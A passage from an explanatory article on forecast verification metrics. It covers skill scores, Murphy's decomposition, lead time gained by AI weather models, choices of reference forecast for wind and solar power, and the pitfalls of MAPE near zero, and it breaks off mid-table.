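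Normalised errors cause the same confusion, because a fall in nMAE (capacity) from 5% to 4% is both a drop of one percentage point and a 20% reduction in error. ECMWF reports that the AIFS's errors are 5 to 15% lower than those of its physics-based model for most weather variables. This reduction is relative to the physics-based model's error, so the ratio of the AIFS's error to that model's error is between 0.85 and 0.95.

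### The same construction under other names

Several well-known measures are skill scores or error ratios with a particular reference built in.

| Measure | Errors | Built-in reference | Reported as |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² on test data | squared | mean of the test period | skill |
| Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency | squared | mean observed flow in the test period | skill |
| Out-of-sample R², historical mean | squared | mean of earlier data | skill |
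| Mean absolute scaled error | absolute | naive one-step forecast on earlier data | error ratio |

The R² values of 0.75 at site A and 0.68 at site B, from the previous section, are MSE skill scores against a forecast that always gives the mean of the four hours. Hydrologists use the same formula for models of river flow and call it the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, after the researchers who proposed it in 1970. An efficiency of 0 means that the model does no better than always predicting the average flow, and a negative one means that it does worse. When a straight line is fitted to data, R² is the square of a correlation and cannot be negative, but it can be negative on new data.

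A has more skill than B against the mean, but B has more against persistence, with 79% to A's 64%. The next section discusses which reference to trust.

Nobody knows the mean of the test period when the forecasts are made, so some researchers use the mean of earlier data instead, especially in economics. If that earlier mean is m, the MSE of always forecasting m is

MSE of m = variance of the observations + (ȳ − m)²

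At A the variance is 250 MW² and ȳ is 30 MW. With an earlier mean of 40 MW, the reference's MSE would be 350 MW² and the forecast's skill would be 1 − 63/350 = 82%, up from 75%. The squared difference between the two means is never negative, so the score against an earlier mean is never lower than the score against the test period's own mean. Both scores are called "out-of-sample R²", so it helps to check which one a paper means.

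Hyndman and Koehler's *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* introduces the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) and presents it as the best available measure. MASE divides the forecast's MAE by the MAE of the naive method (one-step persistence) on the data used to fit the model. A MASE of 2 means that the forecast's errors are on average about twice as large as the naive method's on the fitting data. Lower is better, and 1 − MASE resembles a skill score.

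The MASE doesn't quite measure improvement over persistence, because it divides the forecast's error in one period by persistence's error in another. Suppose A's output had changed by 8 MW an hour on average during the fitting period. The forecast's MASE would be 7.5/8 = 0.94, which suggests that it barely beats persistence. But the ratio of the two errors over the same four hours is 0.6, because output changed faster than usual that afternoon and persistence did badly. The lead times can differ too. Hyndman and Koehler applied the MASE to the M3-competition, a large forecasting contest, at every lead time, always dividing by persistence's one-step error. A MASE of 1.5 at twelve steps ahead therefore doesn't show that persistence would have been better at that lead time.

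In exchange, the MASE needs only one test forecast, because its fixed denominator comes from the longer fitting record. Hyndman and Koehler object that a ratio computed on the test data needs several forecasts of the same series.

### Murphy's decomposition

A skill score doesn't show why a forecast is imperfect. In 1988 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split MSE skill against climatology into three parts that are each easy to interpret. In the simplest version, climatology is the mean of the test period, so the score is the R² from above.

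The starting point is again the split of the MSE into squared bias and error variance. Because each error is a difference between two quantities, its variance can be split further:

variance of errors = s_f² + s_y² − 2·r·s_f·s_y

where s_f and s_y are the standard deviations of the forecasts and observations, and r is the correlation between them. The reference's MSE is s_y². Dividing by it, subtracting from 1 and completing the square gives

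MSE skill = r² − (r − s_f/s_y)² − (bias/s_y)²

The squared correlation is the skill that the forecast could have, and the other two terms are penalties. The last is for being too high or too low on average. The middle one is for having the wrong scale, meaning forecasts that swing too much or too little. For the two sites:

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation | 0.869 | 0.945 |
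| Scale penalty | −0.096 | −0.242 |
| Bias penalty | −0.025 | −0.022 |
| MSE skill against the mean | 0.748 | 0.681 |

B's forecasts follow the rises and falls of the wind more closely than A's, but they vary too little. Output at B ranged from 0.1 to 2.0 MW while the forecasts ranged only from 0.6 to 1.5 MW, and the resulting errors cancel B's advantage over A.

The scale penalty is zero when s_f/s_y equals r, so a forecast that varies as much as the observations is penalised unless r = 1. For example, an unbiased forecast with a correlation of 0.5 and the same variance as the observations has a skill of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, the same as always forecasting the mean. Halving its deviations from the mean raises its skill to 0.25. An uncertain forecaster can therefore lower the MSE by forecasting closer to the mean, which is a drawback for users who care about extremes.

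*Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification* (Murphy and Epstein, 1989) applies this to the anomaly correlation, a popular measure in weather forecasting that correlates forecast and observed departures from climatology. The square of the anomaly correlation measures potential rather than actual skill, because a correlation ignores both penalties.

The economists Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) had earlier reached an equivalent result, splitting the squared error into a mean component, a slope component and a residual (*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, 2026). At site A these are 6.25, 24.1 and 32.7 MW², which add up to the MSE of 63. A constant correction removes only the mean component. Also stretching A's forecasts by a factor of 1.5 around their mean would remove the slope component and reduce the RMSE from 7.94 to 5.7 MW. Fitting the same calculation to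 a year of earlier data, instead of these four hours, is a reasonable way to find out whether a model needs better information or just rescaling.

*Comparison of indicators to evaluate the performance of climate models* (2023) includes Murphy's formula among its measures and cites earlier work that used it to rank global climate models by how well they reproduced Central America's seasonal cycles and the effects of El Niño. The algebra is longer for other reference forecasts. *General Decompositions of MSE-Based Skill Scores* (Murphy, 1996) works it out for persistence and for a weighted combination of persistence and climatology.

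### Lead time gained

Someone deciding when to evacuate a coast may find a skill of 38% hard to use. An alternative is the lead time gained, which is how much earlier the new forecast reaches the accuracy of the old one. Forecast errors usually grow with lead time, so both models' errors can be plotted as curves against it. The skill score is the vertical gap between the two curves, as a fraction of the upper one, and the lead time gained is the horizontal gap.

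For example, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, Nature, August 2026) tested Google DeepMind's hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones, on storms worldwide from 2023 and 2024. The model produces an ensemble of 50 or more possible forecasts. The paper scored the average track and compared it with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and GenCast, an earlier AI model from DeepMind. A forecast counted only if every model had produced one for the same storm and lead time, so all the errors come from the same cases.

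At five days the average track error of WeatherNext Cyclones was 230 km:

| Reference | Its error at five days | Skill of WeatherNext Cyclones | Lead time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | 370 km | 38% | just over 30 hours |
| GenCast | 335 km | 31% | about 24 hours |

The ECMWF curve passes 230 km at about 3.75 days, and five days minus 3.75 is 1.25 days, or 30 hours. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that, on average, three-day forecasts are now as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

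The lead time gained depends on how fast the reference's error grows. Suppose a reference's track error grows by 100 km a day and a new model's by 80 km a day. The new model has 20% skill at every lead time, but its gain in lead time rises from about five hours at one day to a full day at five days. The gain also depends on which forecast's error is used as the starting point. The new model's five-day error of 400 km equals the reference's at four days, a gain of one day, while the reference's five-day error of 500 km equals the new model's at 6.25 days, a gain of 1.25 days. Alet and colleagues use the first comparison.

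Their results for general weather also show gains that grow with lead time. On a measure that extends the MAE to ensembles, WeatherNext Cyclones was ahead of the ECMWF ensemble by 16 hours at one day, 26 at three days, 27 at five and 30 at seven. As a share of the lead time, however, the gain shrinks from two-thirds at one day to less than a fifth at seven.

Two practical details affect how many of these hours of gain are real. The first is that the model's output arrives about 6.5 hours after the time of the weather data it starts from. For tracks and intensity, Alet and colleagues therefore scored forecasts from the run six hours earlier, adjusted to the storm's latest observed position. Otherwise, forecasters could not use part of the measured gain in practice. The second is how software finds the storm's centre in a forecast. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*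 (2025), on the same type of model, also found a gain of about 24 hours over GenCast at lead times of 3 to 5.5 days. Part of that gain may have come from forecasting in six-hour steps, which give the tracking software fewer chances to jump to the wrong place. A version with twelve-hour steps did worse but still beat GenCast from two days onwards, so most of the gain came from better forecasts.

DeepMind also describes the improvement as roughly a decade of progress. This converts the gain in accuracy into years using the historical trend, so a given gain counts as more years if past progress was slow. Progress on storm intensity had been slow. WeatherNext Cyclones was a modest 3.75 knots more accurate at three days than HAFS, a specialised US hurricane model, which was as much as physics-based models had gained in ten years.

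The 2026 season has so far supported the track results. Lowry reports figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to September 6. DeepMind's model had lower track errors than every other publicly available model, and its errors at five days were up to 30% lower than those of the center's official forecasts. Its intensity forecasts only matched the official ones, and a method that combines several models was the most accurate. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) describes how, in early October, DeepMind's model placed Hurricane Isaias's landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana. One storm is weak evidence of average skill, but it illustrates the value of an earlier correct forecast.

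The reference for the 30% figure is not independent of the model, because the center began using DeepMind's forecasts in its own official forecasts in 2025. The gap could well be wider against a forecast that ignored DeepMind. The center's forecasters also give up some accuracy on purpose to avoid sudden changes between forecasts, which would confuse people planning an evacuation, so the gap might be narrower against a forecast that aimed only at accuracy.

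Reference forecasts also improve. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) compares DeepMind's newest model with its predecessor, which performs almost identically to WeatherNext Cyclones, and finds relatively small but consistent reductions in track and intensity error. The same model would show much higher skill and many more hours gained against the ECMWF ensemble.

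## Which reference forecast should be the one to beat?

Site B's forecasts have more skill than site A's against persistence but less against the average of the four hours. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, gives the generally agreed rule of using the most accurate naive forecast as the reference. A less accurate reference leaves more error to remove, so it makes every forecast look better. At site A, persistence is more accurate, with an MSE of 175 MW² compared with 250 MW² for the average. At site B, the average is more accurate, with an MSE of 0.455 MW² compared with 0.675 MW² for persistence. Against these references, A's skill is 64% and B's is 68%.

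A weighted average of persistence and climatology can be more accurate than either. The improvement depends on the correlation between the current value and the value at the target time.

### Three references from one formula

Take a steady series, meaning one whose mean m, variance V and correlations do not change over time. Let y₀ be the last measured value, y the value at the target time, and r the correlation between them. A forecast that puts a weight w on persistence and the rest on climatology is

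f = w·y₀ + (1 − w)·m

and its error is

f − y = w(y₀ − m) − (y − m)

To get the MSE, square this and average over many forecasts. Both (y₀ − m)² and (y − m)² average V, and the product (y₀ − m)(y − m) averages rV, so

MSE = w²V − 2wrV + V = V(1 − r²) + V(w − r)²

With w = 1 the forecast is persistence and the MSE is 2V(1 − r). With w = 0 it is climatology and the MSE is V. The last term is never negative, so the MSE is lowest, at V(1 − r²), when w = r.

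| Reference | MSE | r = 0.9 | r = 0.5 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 2V(1 − r) | 0.20V | 1.00V | 2.00V |
| Climatology | V | 1.00V | 1.00V | 1.00V |
| Best combination | V(1 − r²) | 0.19V | 0.75V | 1.00V |

Persistence is better than climatology when r is above 0.5 and worse when it is below. The combination helps most at r = 0.5, where its MSE is 25% lower than that of the other two. At r = 0.9, its MSE is only 5% lower than persistence's.

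At r = 0, persistence has twice the MSE of climatology, because its error contains two unrelated departures from the mean, one in the forecast and one in the observation. If r is negative, persistence does even worse, and its best weight in the combination is also negative. Solar forecasters normally keep the weight between 0 and 1, though, and call the result a "convex combination".

### How the reference changes the verdict

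Suppose r = 0.1, which is plausible for wind a day or more ahead, and a forecast has an MSE of 0.5V. Suppose also that another forecast, for a short lead time with r = 0.9, has an MSE of 0.25V. Their MSE skill is:

| Reference | Forecast with MSE 0.5V, r = 0.1 | Forecast with MSE 0.25V, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 72% | −25% |
| Climatology | 50% | 75% |
| Best combination | 49.5% | −32% |

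Persistence is too easy to beat at the long lead time, and climatology is too easy to beat at the short one. Always forecasting the mean gives 44% skill against persistence at r = 0.1, without any knowledge of tomorrow's weather. The short-range forecast has 75% skill against climatology, but repeating the last measurement would be more accurate.

For the two wind farms, the weight on persistence that minimises the MSE over the four hours is 0.60 at A and 0.39 at B. The combination's MSE is 115 MW² at A and 0.30 MW² at B, so the forecasts' skill against it is 45% at A and 52% at B. B's forecast still has the higher skill, but both figures are well below those in the previous section. They may be too low, because the weights and averages come from the same four hours as the test.

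### A Danish wind farm

Torben Nielsen, Alfred Joensen and three colleagues proposed the combination as a reference for wind power in 1998, in a paper reprinted in Joensen's *Short-Term Wind Power Prediction* (2002). They used half-hourly output from a wind farm at Hollandsbjerg in Denmark, with 4,380 values from a summer and the same number from a winter. The correlation between output at one time and output half an hour later was 0.968 in both seasons. By the formulas above, persistence would have an MSE of 0.064V at that horizon and the combination 0.063V.

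If the correlation kept shrinking by the same factor every half hour, it would fall to 0.5 after about 11 hours, and climatology would be the better reference after that. The measured correlations followed that curve only at short lead times. In summer they rose and fell with a daily rhythm, because the wind at Danish latitudes has a strong daily cycle then. Nielsen and colleagues therefore advise calculating the correlation separately for each lead time and never using one wind farm's correlation for another.

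They also compared the RMSE of the three references over a full year. Up to about three hours ahead, the combination was almost identical to persistence, and beyond about 24 hours it was close to the mean. In between, it was clearly better than both. They attribute the three-hour limit to the large-scale flow of the atmosphere, which changes on roughly that time scale.

Madsen, Pinson and colleagues proposed a standard protocol for evaluating wind power forecasts, and described several reference models, in *Standardizing the performance evaluation of short-term wind prediction models*. Persistence alone is not enough as a reference. Suppose a forecast has an RMSE skill against persistence of −10% at the first hour and 55% at long lead times. The skill may rise only because persistence's error grows faster than the forecast's, which makes the long-range forecast look better than it is.

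If r is close to zero at the longer lead times, the RMSE of persistence is about √2 times that of climatology, so always forecasting the mean would already score about 29% against persistence. The forecast's RMSE is then roughly 0.45 × 1.41 = 0.64 times that of climatology, which is a skill of about 36%. The forecast is still useful, but its skill is about a third lower than the 55% measured against persistence.

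The −10% skill score is misleading in the other direction, since it makes a fairly accurate forecast look poor. With a one-hour correlation of 0.94, about what the Danish data suggest, persistence has an MSE of 0.12V. A forecast with a 10% higher RMSE has an MSE of about 0.145V, so it still explains about 85% of the variance. Even so, a grid operator should use the last measurement for that hour, or a model that includes it.

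### Daily and yearly cycles

Many series have a cycle that makes plain persistence a poor reference. Electricity demand at 3 a.m. is a weak predictor of demand at 3 p.m., so a better reference is the value at the same hour yesterday, or the same hour a week ago if weekends differ from weekdays. A shop might use sales in the same week last year, so that its reference forecast for Christmas is based on the previous Christmas and not on late November.

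These seasonal references are persistence with a longer gap, so their MSE is 2V(1 − r), where r is the correlation at that gap. Suppose demand has a correlation of −0.5 with its value 12 hours earlier and 0.9 with its value 24 hours earlier. For a forecast 12 hours ahead, plain persistence would have an MSE of 3V, and a seasonal reference that repeats the value from 24 hours before the target time would have an MSE of 0.2V. A model with an MSE of 0.3V would have 90% skill against plain persistence and −50% against the seasonal reference.

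A growing series needs one more correction. If a shop's sales grow by 10% a year, last year's figure is on average 9% too low, and a forecast that gets only the growth right will have skill against it. Scaling last year's figure up by the growth so far this year makes a fairer reference.

### Clear-sky persistence

For sunshine, forecasters can calculate much of the cycle in advance. A clear-sky model estimates the irradiance that would reach the ground without clouds, given the place, date and time. Dividing the measured irradiance by this value gives the clear-sky index, which is near 1 under a clear sky and lower under cloud. Clear-sky persistence assumes that the index stays the same:

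forecast = measured irradiance now × (clear-sky irradiance at the target time / clear-sky irradiance now)

Suppose an instrument measures 300 watts per square metre at nine in the morning, when the clear-sky value is 500, so the index is 0.6. If the clear-sky value at noon is 900, keeping the index at 0.6 gives a noon forecast of 540. Plain persistence would forecast 300. If the clouds stayed the same, that would be 240 too low, only because the sun is higher at noon.

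Using plain persistence instead of clear-sky persistence as the reference can account for much of a reported improvement. Voyant, Despotovic and colleagues (2025), in *NICEk Metrics*, tested clear-sky persistence and an autoregressive model (a weighted sum of past values) on synthetic series that imitate sunshine. Averaged over three error measures, clear-sky persistence had about 65% of plain persistence's error and the autoregressive model about 60%. The autoregressive model's skill was therefore about 40% against plain persistence but about 8% against clear-sky persistence.

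Many solar papers call clear-sky persistence "smart persistence", but papers that use the term, including *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting*, do not all mean the same thing by it. *Intra-day solar irradiation forecast using RLS filters and satellite images* (2020) cites one paper that uses it for repeating the last clear-sky index and another that uses it for averaging the last several values, with more values for longer lead times. Averaging one value gives simple clear-sky persistence, and averaging very many approaches climatology. The number of values that gives the lowest error rises with lead time, so smart persistence with a limit on that number eventually becomes worse than climatology.

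Day-ahead forecasts need a further adjustment. A forecaster who issues tomorrow's forecast at ten in the morning does not yet know how cloudy this afternoon will be, so the latest known value for three o'clock is yesterday's, 48 hours before the target. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* therefore describes a day-ahead reference that carries over the clear-sky index from 48 hours earlier. A reference based on this afternoon's value would rely on information the forecaster lacked and make the forecaster's skill look too low.

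### From Murphy to the solar recommendation

The combination was slow to be adopted. According to Murphy's 1992 paper, meteorologists had worked out more than 30 years earlier when climatology is better than persistence, and had shown at about the same time that a combination is better than both. He was surprised that these results had had so little effect on practice. He expected that using the combination would lower the skill scores of many operational weather forecasts, which may be partly why it was not popular. In 1998, Nielsen and colleagues derived the same weights for wind power without citing him.

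Dazhi Yang made the case for combining climatology and persistence in two solar forecasting papers. *Making reference solar forecasts with climatology, persistence, and their optimal convex combination* (2019) derives the relationship between the three references and finds that the correlation at the lead time is the main guide to choosing between them. *Standard of reference in operational day-ahead deterministic solar forecasting* (2019) compares them on a year of hourly day-ahead forecasts for 32 sites around the world and recommends the combination to avoid exaggerating skill. In AIP Publishing's *New Standard of Reference for Assessing Solar Forecast Proposed* (2019), a press release about the second paper, Yang complains that "all papers claim superiority, which is clearly not possible".

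The next year, in *Verification of deterministic solar forecasts*, Yang, Alessandrini and 31 colleagues (2020) also "highly recommended" the RMSE skill score against the best combination of climatology and persistence. They argue that a common measure and a common reference allow comparisons between models, places and periods, "with appropriate caveats". For solar data, forecasters apply the combination to the clear-sky index. If the index is 0.6 now, its long-term average is 0.7 and r is 0.5, the combined index is 0.65, and the noon forecast in the example above becomes 585 watts per square metre.

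Alonso-Suárez, Aicardi and Marchesoni-Acland (2022), in *Analysis of persistence-based solar irradiance forecasting benchmarks*, tested the recommendation at four sites in the Pampa Húmeda, in south-eastern South America. All their references used the clear-sky index. On hourly data, the combination had a lower RMSE than the other references at every lead time. It was almost as good as a regression on the last five values, which suggests that measurements from the site alone contain little more that a simple linear model could use. On ten-minute data, an average of recent values came close to the combination for about the first hour.

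### Which error is the reference tuned for?

The same South American test gives the best reason not to treat the combination as a universal standard. Judged by MAE, plain persistence of the clear-sky index was a competitive reference up to about three hours ahead, but it was easy to beat by RMSE. On the ten-minute data, averaging the best number of recent values for each lead time gave the lowest MAE. Climatology did much worse by MAE than by RMSE.

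This happens because the weight w = r minimises only the squared error. The constant with the lowest MSE is the mean, while the one with the lowest MAE is the median, and the two can be far apart when many hours are clear and a few are very cloudy. Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, conclude that an MAE skill score needs a combination fitted to minimise the MAE. Otherwise a forecast tuned for MAE is compared with a reference tuned for squared error, which makes the reference too easy to beat.

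They also propose a way to keep the RMSE skill score for forecasts that were tuned for MAE. It first gives the forecast the best straight-line correction for squared error. After that correction the forecast's MSE is V(1 − ρ²), where ρ is its correlation with the observations. The combination's error has the same form, V(1 − r²), because the combination is just persistence after the same kind of correction. The potential RMSE skill is therefore

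1 − √((1 − ρ²) / (1 − r²))

With ρ = 0.8 and r = 0.5 it is 31%. The formula also shows that a forecast can beat the combination only if it correlates with the observations more strongly than the last measurement does. Like the squared correlation in Murphy's decomposition, the formula measures potential skill, so a badly biased forecast can still get a high score, as Mayer and Yang point out.

The best reference can also depend on the purpose of the test. According to AIP Publishing, Yang found that the combination was the best reference for assessing reliability, but a form of persistence that follows hourly changes in the weather was better for assessing how well a forecast distinguishes between situations.

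### Are all baselines arbitrary?

In 2025, Voyant and colleagues objected that skill scores depend on arbitrary baselines. Clear-sky models vary in complexity and accuracy, so two papers that report skill against clear-sky persistence may have used noticeably different references. Voyant and colleagues proposed NICE (Normalized Informed Comparison of Errors), a family of measures that divide a model's error by that of plain persistence at the same lead time. NICE₁ uses the MAE, NICE₂ the RMSE, and NICE₃ a similar average of cubed errors, which gives large errors even more weight. NICE_Σ is a weighted average of the three.

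The complaint about clear-sky models is fair, but NICE still uses a baseline. NICE₂ is the ratio of the forecast's RMSE to that of persistence, so 1 minus NICE₂ is the ordinary skill score. NICE fixes the baseline as plain persistence, which is one of the easiest to beat for sunshine, but it needs only the measurements, so anyone can reproduce it.

Their own results show the drawback. They forecast irradiance at 68 stations in Spain from 30 minutes to six hours ahead. For their better model, a type of neural network that trains quickly, the typical results were:

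| Lead time | NICE_Σ | nRMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 2 hours | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| 6 hours | 0.29 | 0.35 |

A lower NICE is better, so by this measure the model improved with lead time, even though its error nearly doubled. Voyant and colleagues instead describe the fall in NICE_Σ as a clear reflection of the model's declining accuracy. Dividing the nRMSE by NICE_Σ suggests that persistence's own error rose about fivefold, from roughly 0.25 to 1.2, though this is only approximate because NICE_Σ mixes three kinds of error. The invented wind example shows the same effect, but here the sun's movement across the sky makes it stronger.

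They also report that NICE separates models better than nRMSE does. At 30 minutes, the difference between two models was statistically significant by NICE_Σ (p < 0.001) but not by nRMSE (p = 0.059). This makes sense because some stations are much cloudier than others, and dividing by each station's persistence error removes part of that variation. Any skill score calculated station by station has the same advantage, so the test supports dividing by a reference but doesn't help with choosing one.

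With a different type of baseline, skill can fall with lead time. *The added value of combining solar irradiance data and forecasts* (Lauret, Alonso-Suárez and colleagues, 2024) compared probabilistic forecasts at eight European sites, scoring them against a trivial baseline with a measure that extends the MAE to such forecasts. The best methods combined ground measurements, satellite images and weather models. Their skill was 42% to 46% up to two hours ahead and 27% to 32% from two to six hours. The skill of methods without the combined input dropped from 33–43% to 8–16%. These figures and NICE's give opposite impressions of how the skill of solar forecasts changes with lead time.

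### The forecast already in service

For a company that already buys a forecast, that forecast is the one to beat, rather than persistence, because the company will keep using it if it doesn't switch. Researchers have a similar reason to compare a new model with the best existing one. Gneiting, Lerch and Schulz (2023), in *Probabilistic solar forecasting*, quote a 2020 review of energy forecasting, according to which many papers avoid comparisons with established and state-of-the-art models, and some skip even the naive ones.

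*Assessment and added value estimation of an ensemble approach* (2015), on solar radiation forecasts, uses both kinds of reference. It scores an ensemble against climatology to relate the ensemble's performance to how variable the sunshine is, then against the control forecast, a single run of the model, to estimate what the ensemble adds.

But the forecast in service is a poor reference for comparing results between companies or countries. It differs from place to place, it changes whenever the supplier upgrades it, and outsiders usually can't get hold of it. It can also be bad. Suppose r = 0.5 and the existing forecast has an MSE of 0.90V. A new forecast with an MSE of 0.72V has 20% skill against the existing one but only 4% against the combination, which has an MSE of 0.75V and costs almost nothing. The company should probably drop its existing forecast, but it may not need to buy the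 new one.

It makes sense to report both scores and the reference forecasts' errors. A reader can then convert a skill score from one reference to another by multiplying error ratios, in this example 0.80 × 1.20 = 0.96.

### What data may the reference use?

A reference should use only data that the forecaster could have had when issuing the forecast. Persistence should use the latest measurement that had arrived by then. Climatology and the combination should use a mean and correlation calculated from a period before the test. Gneiting and colleagues, for example, fitted their reference and their models on data from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on 2020.

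Using the test period's own mean, as R² does, makes the reference a little too strong, while estimates from earlier data weaken it. In the formula for the combination, a weight w that differs from r and a mean that is wrong by an amount δ raise the error to

MSE = V(1 − r²) + V(w − r)² + (1 − w)²δ²

Suppose the true correlation is 0.5 but the earlier data give 0.6, and the earlier mean is wrong by 0.3 standard deviations. The MSE rises by about 3%, from 0.75V to 0.774V. The MSE of climatology alone would rise by 9%, because climatology puts its full weight on the mean.

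With real data the effect can be just as small. Alonso-Suárez and colleagues tested their references on 2020 data after fitting them on 2019 and again after fitting them on 2020 itself, and found only slight differences. They expect a reference updated continuously with the latest data to fall between the two. The test covered only one region and one pair of years, so it isn't conclusive, but a full year of fitting data seems to be enough for solar references there.

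Short tests are riskier. At site A, four hours of data determine both the mean and the weight, so the combination fits chance variations that afternoon as well as the wind's usual behaviour. If developers retrain the model under test every month, they should refit the reference every month too. If the model is trained on three years of data, the reference should be fitted to the same three years.

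Each site also needs its own mean and correlations (a later section covers the problems with sharing a mean across sites). A new wind farm has no record from which to estimate either, so until it builds one up, persistence is the only one of the three references it can use. But at lead times beyond a few hours, a high skill score against persistence is weak evidence that the forecast is good.

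## What goes wrong when values approach zero?

The MAPE divides each error by the observation for the same hour and then averages, so a single hour of very low output can decide the whole score:

MAPE = (1/N) Σ |eᵢ| / |yᵢ|

| Hour | Site A, error / observation | | Site B, error / observation | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / 50 | 20% | 0.5 / 2.0 | 25% |
| 2 | 4 / 40 | 10% | 0.2 / 1.0 | 20% |
| 3 | 6 / 20 | 30% | 0.5 / 0.1 | 500% |
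| 4 | 10 / 10 | 100% | 0.2 / 0.9 | 22% |
| Average | | 40% | | 142% |

Hour 3, when the farm delivered 0.1 MW, accounts for 88% of B's total. The forecast missed by 0.5 MW in both hours 1 and 3, but hour 3 counts 20 times as much because output was 20 times lower.

MAPE is also very sensitive to small errors in the meter reading. If the true output in hour 3 was 0.05 MW instead of 0.1 MW, B's MAPE is 292%. If it was 0.15 MW, the MAPE is 92%. Here, a difference of 0.5% of capacity in one reading changes the MAPE by 50 percentage points or more, and a reading of exactly zero makes it undefined.

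A longer record doesn't solve this. Suppose low outputs are all about equally likely, so the farm delivers between 0.01 and 0.02 MW as often as between 0.11 and 0.12 MW. Hours between 0.01 and 0.1 MW are then ten times rarer than hours between 0.1 and 1 MW, but their percentage errors are roughly ten times larger, so both groups add about the same amount to the expected MAPE. The group from 0.001 to 0.01 MW adds about that amount again, as does each lower group, so in theory the expected MAPE is infinite. In practice, the meter's resolution sets a smallest nonzero output, so the MAPE depends partly on how many decimal places the meter records.

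Retailers have a similar problem with products that sell nothing on most days. Some evaluators drop the days with no sales. Suppose a product sells one unit on 10 days of a month and none on the other 20, and the forecast is one unit every day. Without the zero days, the forecast's MAPE is 0%, although its total for the month is three times the actual sales.

Series that cross zero are even worse. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, report that they regularly find papers in leading machine-learning venues that use the MAPE on series with values between −1 and 1, where it is "clearly inadequate". Researchers can create such series by accident when they rescale their data to a mean of zero before fitting a model, as many do. Rescaling site A's output in this way changes its MAPE from 40% to 50%, with the same forecasts for the same hours.

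### Why low forecasts score well

When observations are positive and forecasts are not negative, an under-forecast has a percentage error of at most 100%, reached when the forecast is zero, but an over-forecast's percentage error has no upper limit. Always forecasting zero therefore gives a MAPE of exactly 100%, which at site B is better than the actual forecast's 142%.

Always forecasting 0.1 MW, B's lowest output, gives an even lower MAPE of 68%. Its MAE is 0.9 MW, compared with 0.35 MW for the actual forecast. Someone choosing between the two by MAPE would pick the constant forecast, even though its average error is more than twice as large.

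An uncertain forecaster has the same incentive. Suppose output tomorrow will be either 50 or 150 MW, with equal probability. The expected MAPE is 33% for a forecast of 50, 67% for a forecast of 100 and 100% for a forecast of 150, although any forecast from 50 to 150 has the same expected MAE. A forecast of 50 has the lowest expected MAPE as long as 150 is less than three times as likely as 50.

In general, the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is a weighted median, with each possible value weighted by 1 divided by that value. At B the 0.1 MW hour has 79% of the weight, so the weighted median is 0.1 MW. A shop that selects or trains its sales models by MAPE will tend to under-order.

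### Symmetric and arctangent versions

Two variants of the MAPE limit how much a single hour can contribute. The symmetric MAPE divides each error by the average of the forecast and the observation:

sMAPE = (1/N) Σ |eᵢ| / ((|fᵢ| + |yᵢ|) / 2)

Its maximum is 200%. Some authors leave out the halving, which makes the maximum 100%, so it helps to check the formula. The arctangent version keeps the ordinary percentage error but passes it through the arctangent, a function that rises almost in step with small numbers and flattens out at π/2, or about 1.57, for very large ones:

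(1/N) Σ arctan(|eᵢ / yᵢ|)

| | MAPE | Symmetric MAPE | Arctangent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 40% | 31% | 0.34 |
| Site B | 142% | 52% | 0.51 |
| Hour 3's share of B's total | 88% | 68% | 68% |
| One hour with zero output and a forecast above zero | undefined | 200% | 1.57 |

Both variants give smaller numbers, but one hour at 0.1 MW still accounts for two-thirds of B's total. The caps also create a new problem when output is zero, because a harmless miss of 0.01 MW gets the same score as the worst possible miss, a forecast of B's full 10 MW capacity.

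The symmetric MAPE isn't symmetric between over- and under-forecasts either. If the observation is 100, a forecast of 150 scores 40% and a forecast of 50 scores 67%, so for a given observation it penalises over-forecasts less than under-forecasts of the same size. It is symmetric in the sense that swapping the forecast and the observation leaves the score unchanged. In the example with 50 or 150 MW, a forecast of either value has an expected score of 50%. The arctangent version still favours low forecasts, as the MAPE does, with an expected score of 0.29 for a forecast of 50 MW and 0.55 for a forecast of 150 MW.

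### When the average is near zero

Dividing the total error by the total observation is much safer. This gives the nMAE (mean) from earlier, which is 25% at A and 35% at B. It is also a MAPE weighted by each hour's output, because multiplying a percentage error by its observation gives back the error. Hour 3 then contributes 36% of B's total, the same as hour 1, because the two errors are the same size.

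Dividing by the mean is safe only when the observations are mostly positive and their mean is well above zero. Net load, which is electricity demand minus wind and solar output, doesn't always meet these conditions. In a district with many solar panels, net load might be 40, 10, −30 and −16 MW over four periods, a mean of 1 MW. If every forecast is off by 2 MW, the nMAE (mean) is 200%. If the last value is −24 MW instead, the mean is −1 MW and the nMAE is −200%, which is meaningless. If a factory with constant, perfectly predictable demand of 20 MW opens in the district, the mean in the first example rises to 21 MW and the nMAE falls to 9.5%, even though the errors haven't changed.

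One fix is to divide by the mean absolute value of the observations, which is 24 MW without the factory and 26 MW with it, so the nMAE is 8.3% or 7.7%. Dividing by the standard deviation gives 7.5% in both cases, because adding a constant doesn't change the spread.

Electricity prices have the same problem because they can go negative when wind and solar output exceeds what the grid can use. If a day's prices are 85, 30, −45 and −62 euros per megawatt-hour, the average is 2 euros, so an MAE of 8 euros is 400% of the average. On a day with an average price of 80 euros, the same MAE is 10%. Yearly averages are less likely to be near zero. Price forecasters may not need to normalise at all, since markets that use the same currency already share a unit, and traders' losses are in euros.

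Temperature is a different case because its zero is arbitrary. Suppose one town has a mean temperature of 2 °C and a forecast MAE of 1.5 °C, while another has a mean of 20 °C and an MAE of 2 °C.

| nMAE (mean) | Cold town | Warm town |
|---|---|---|
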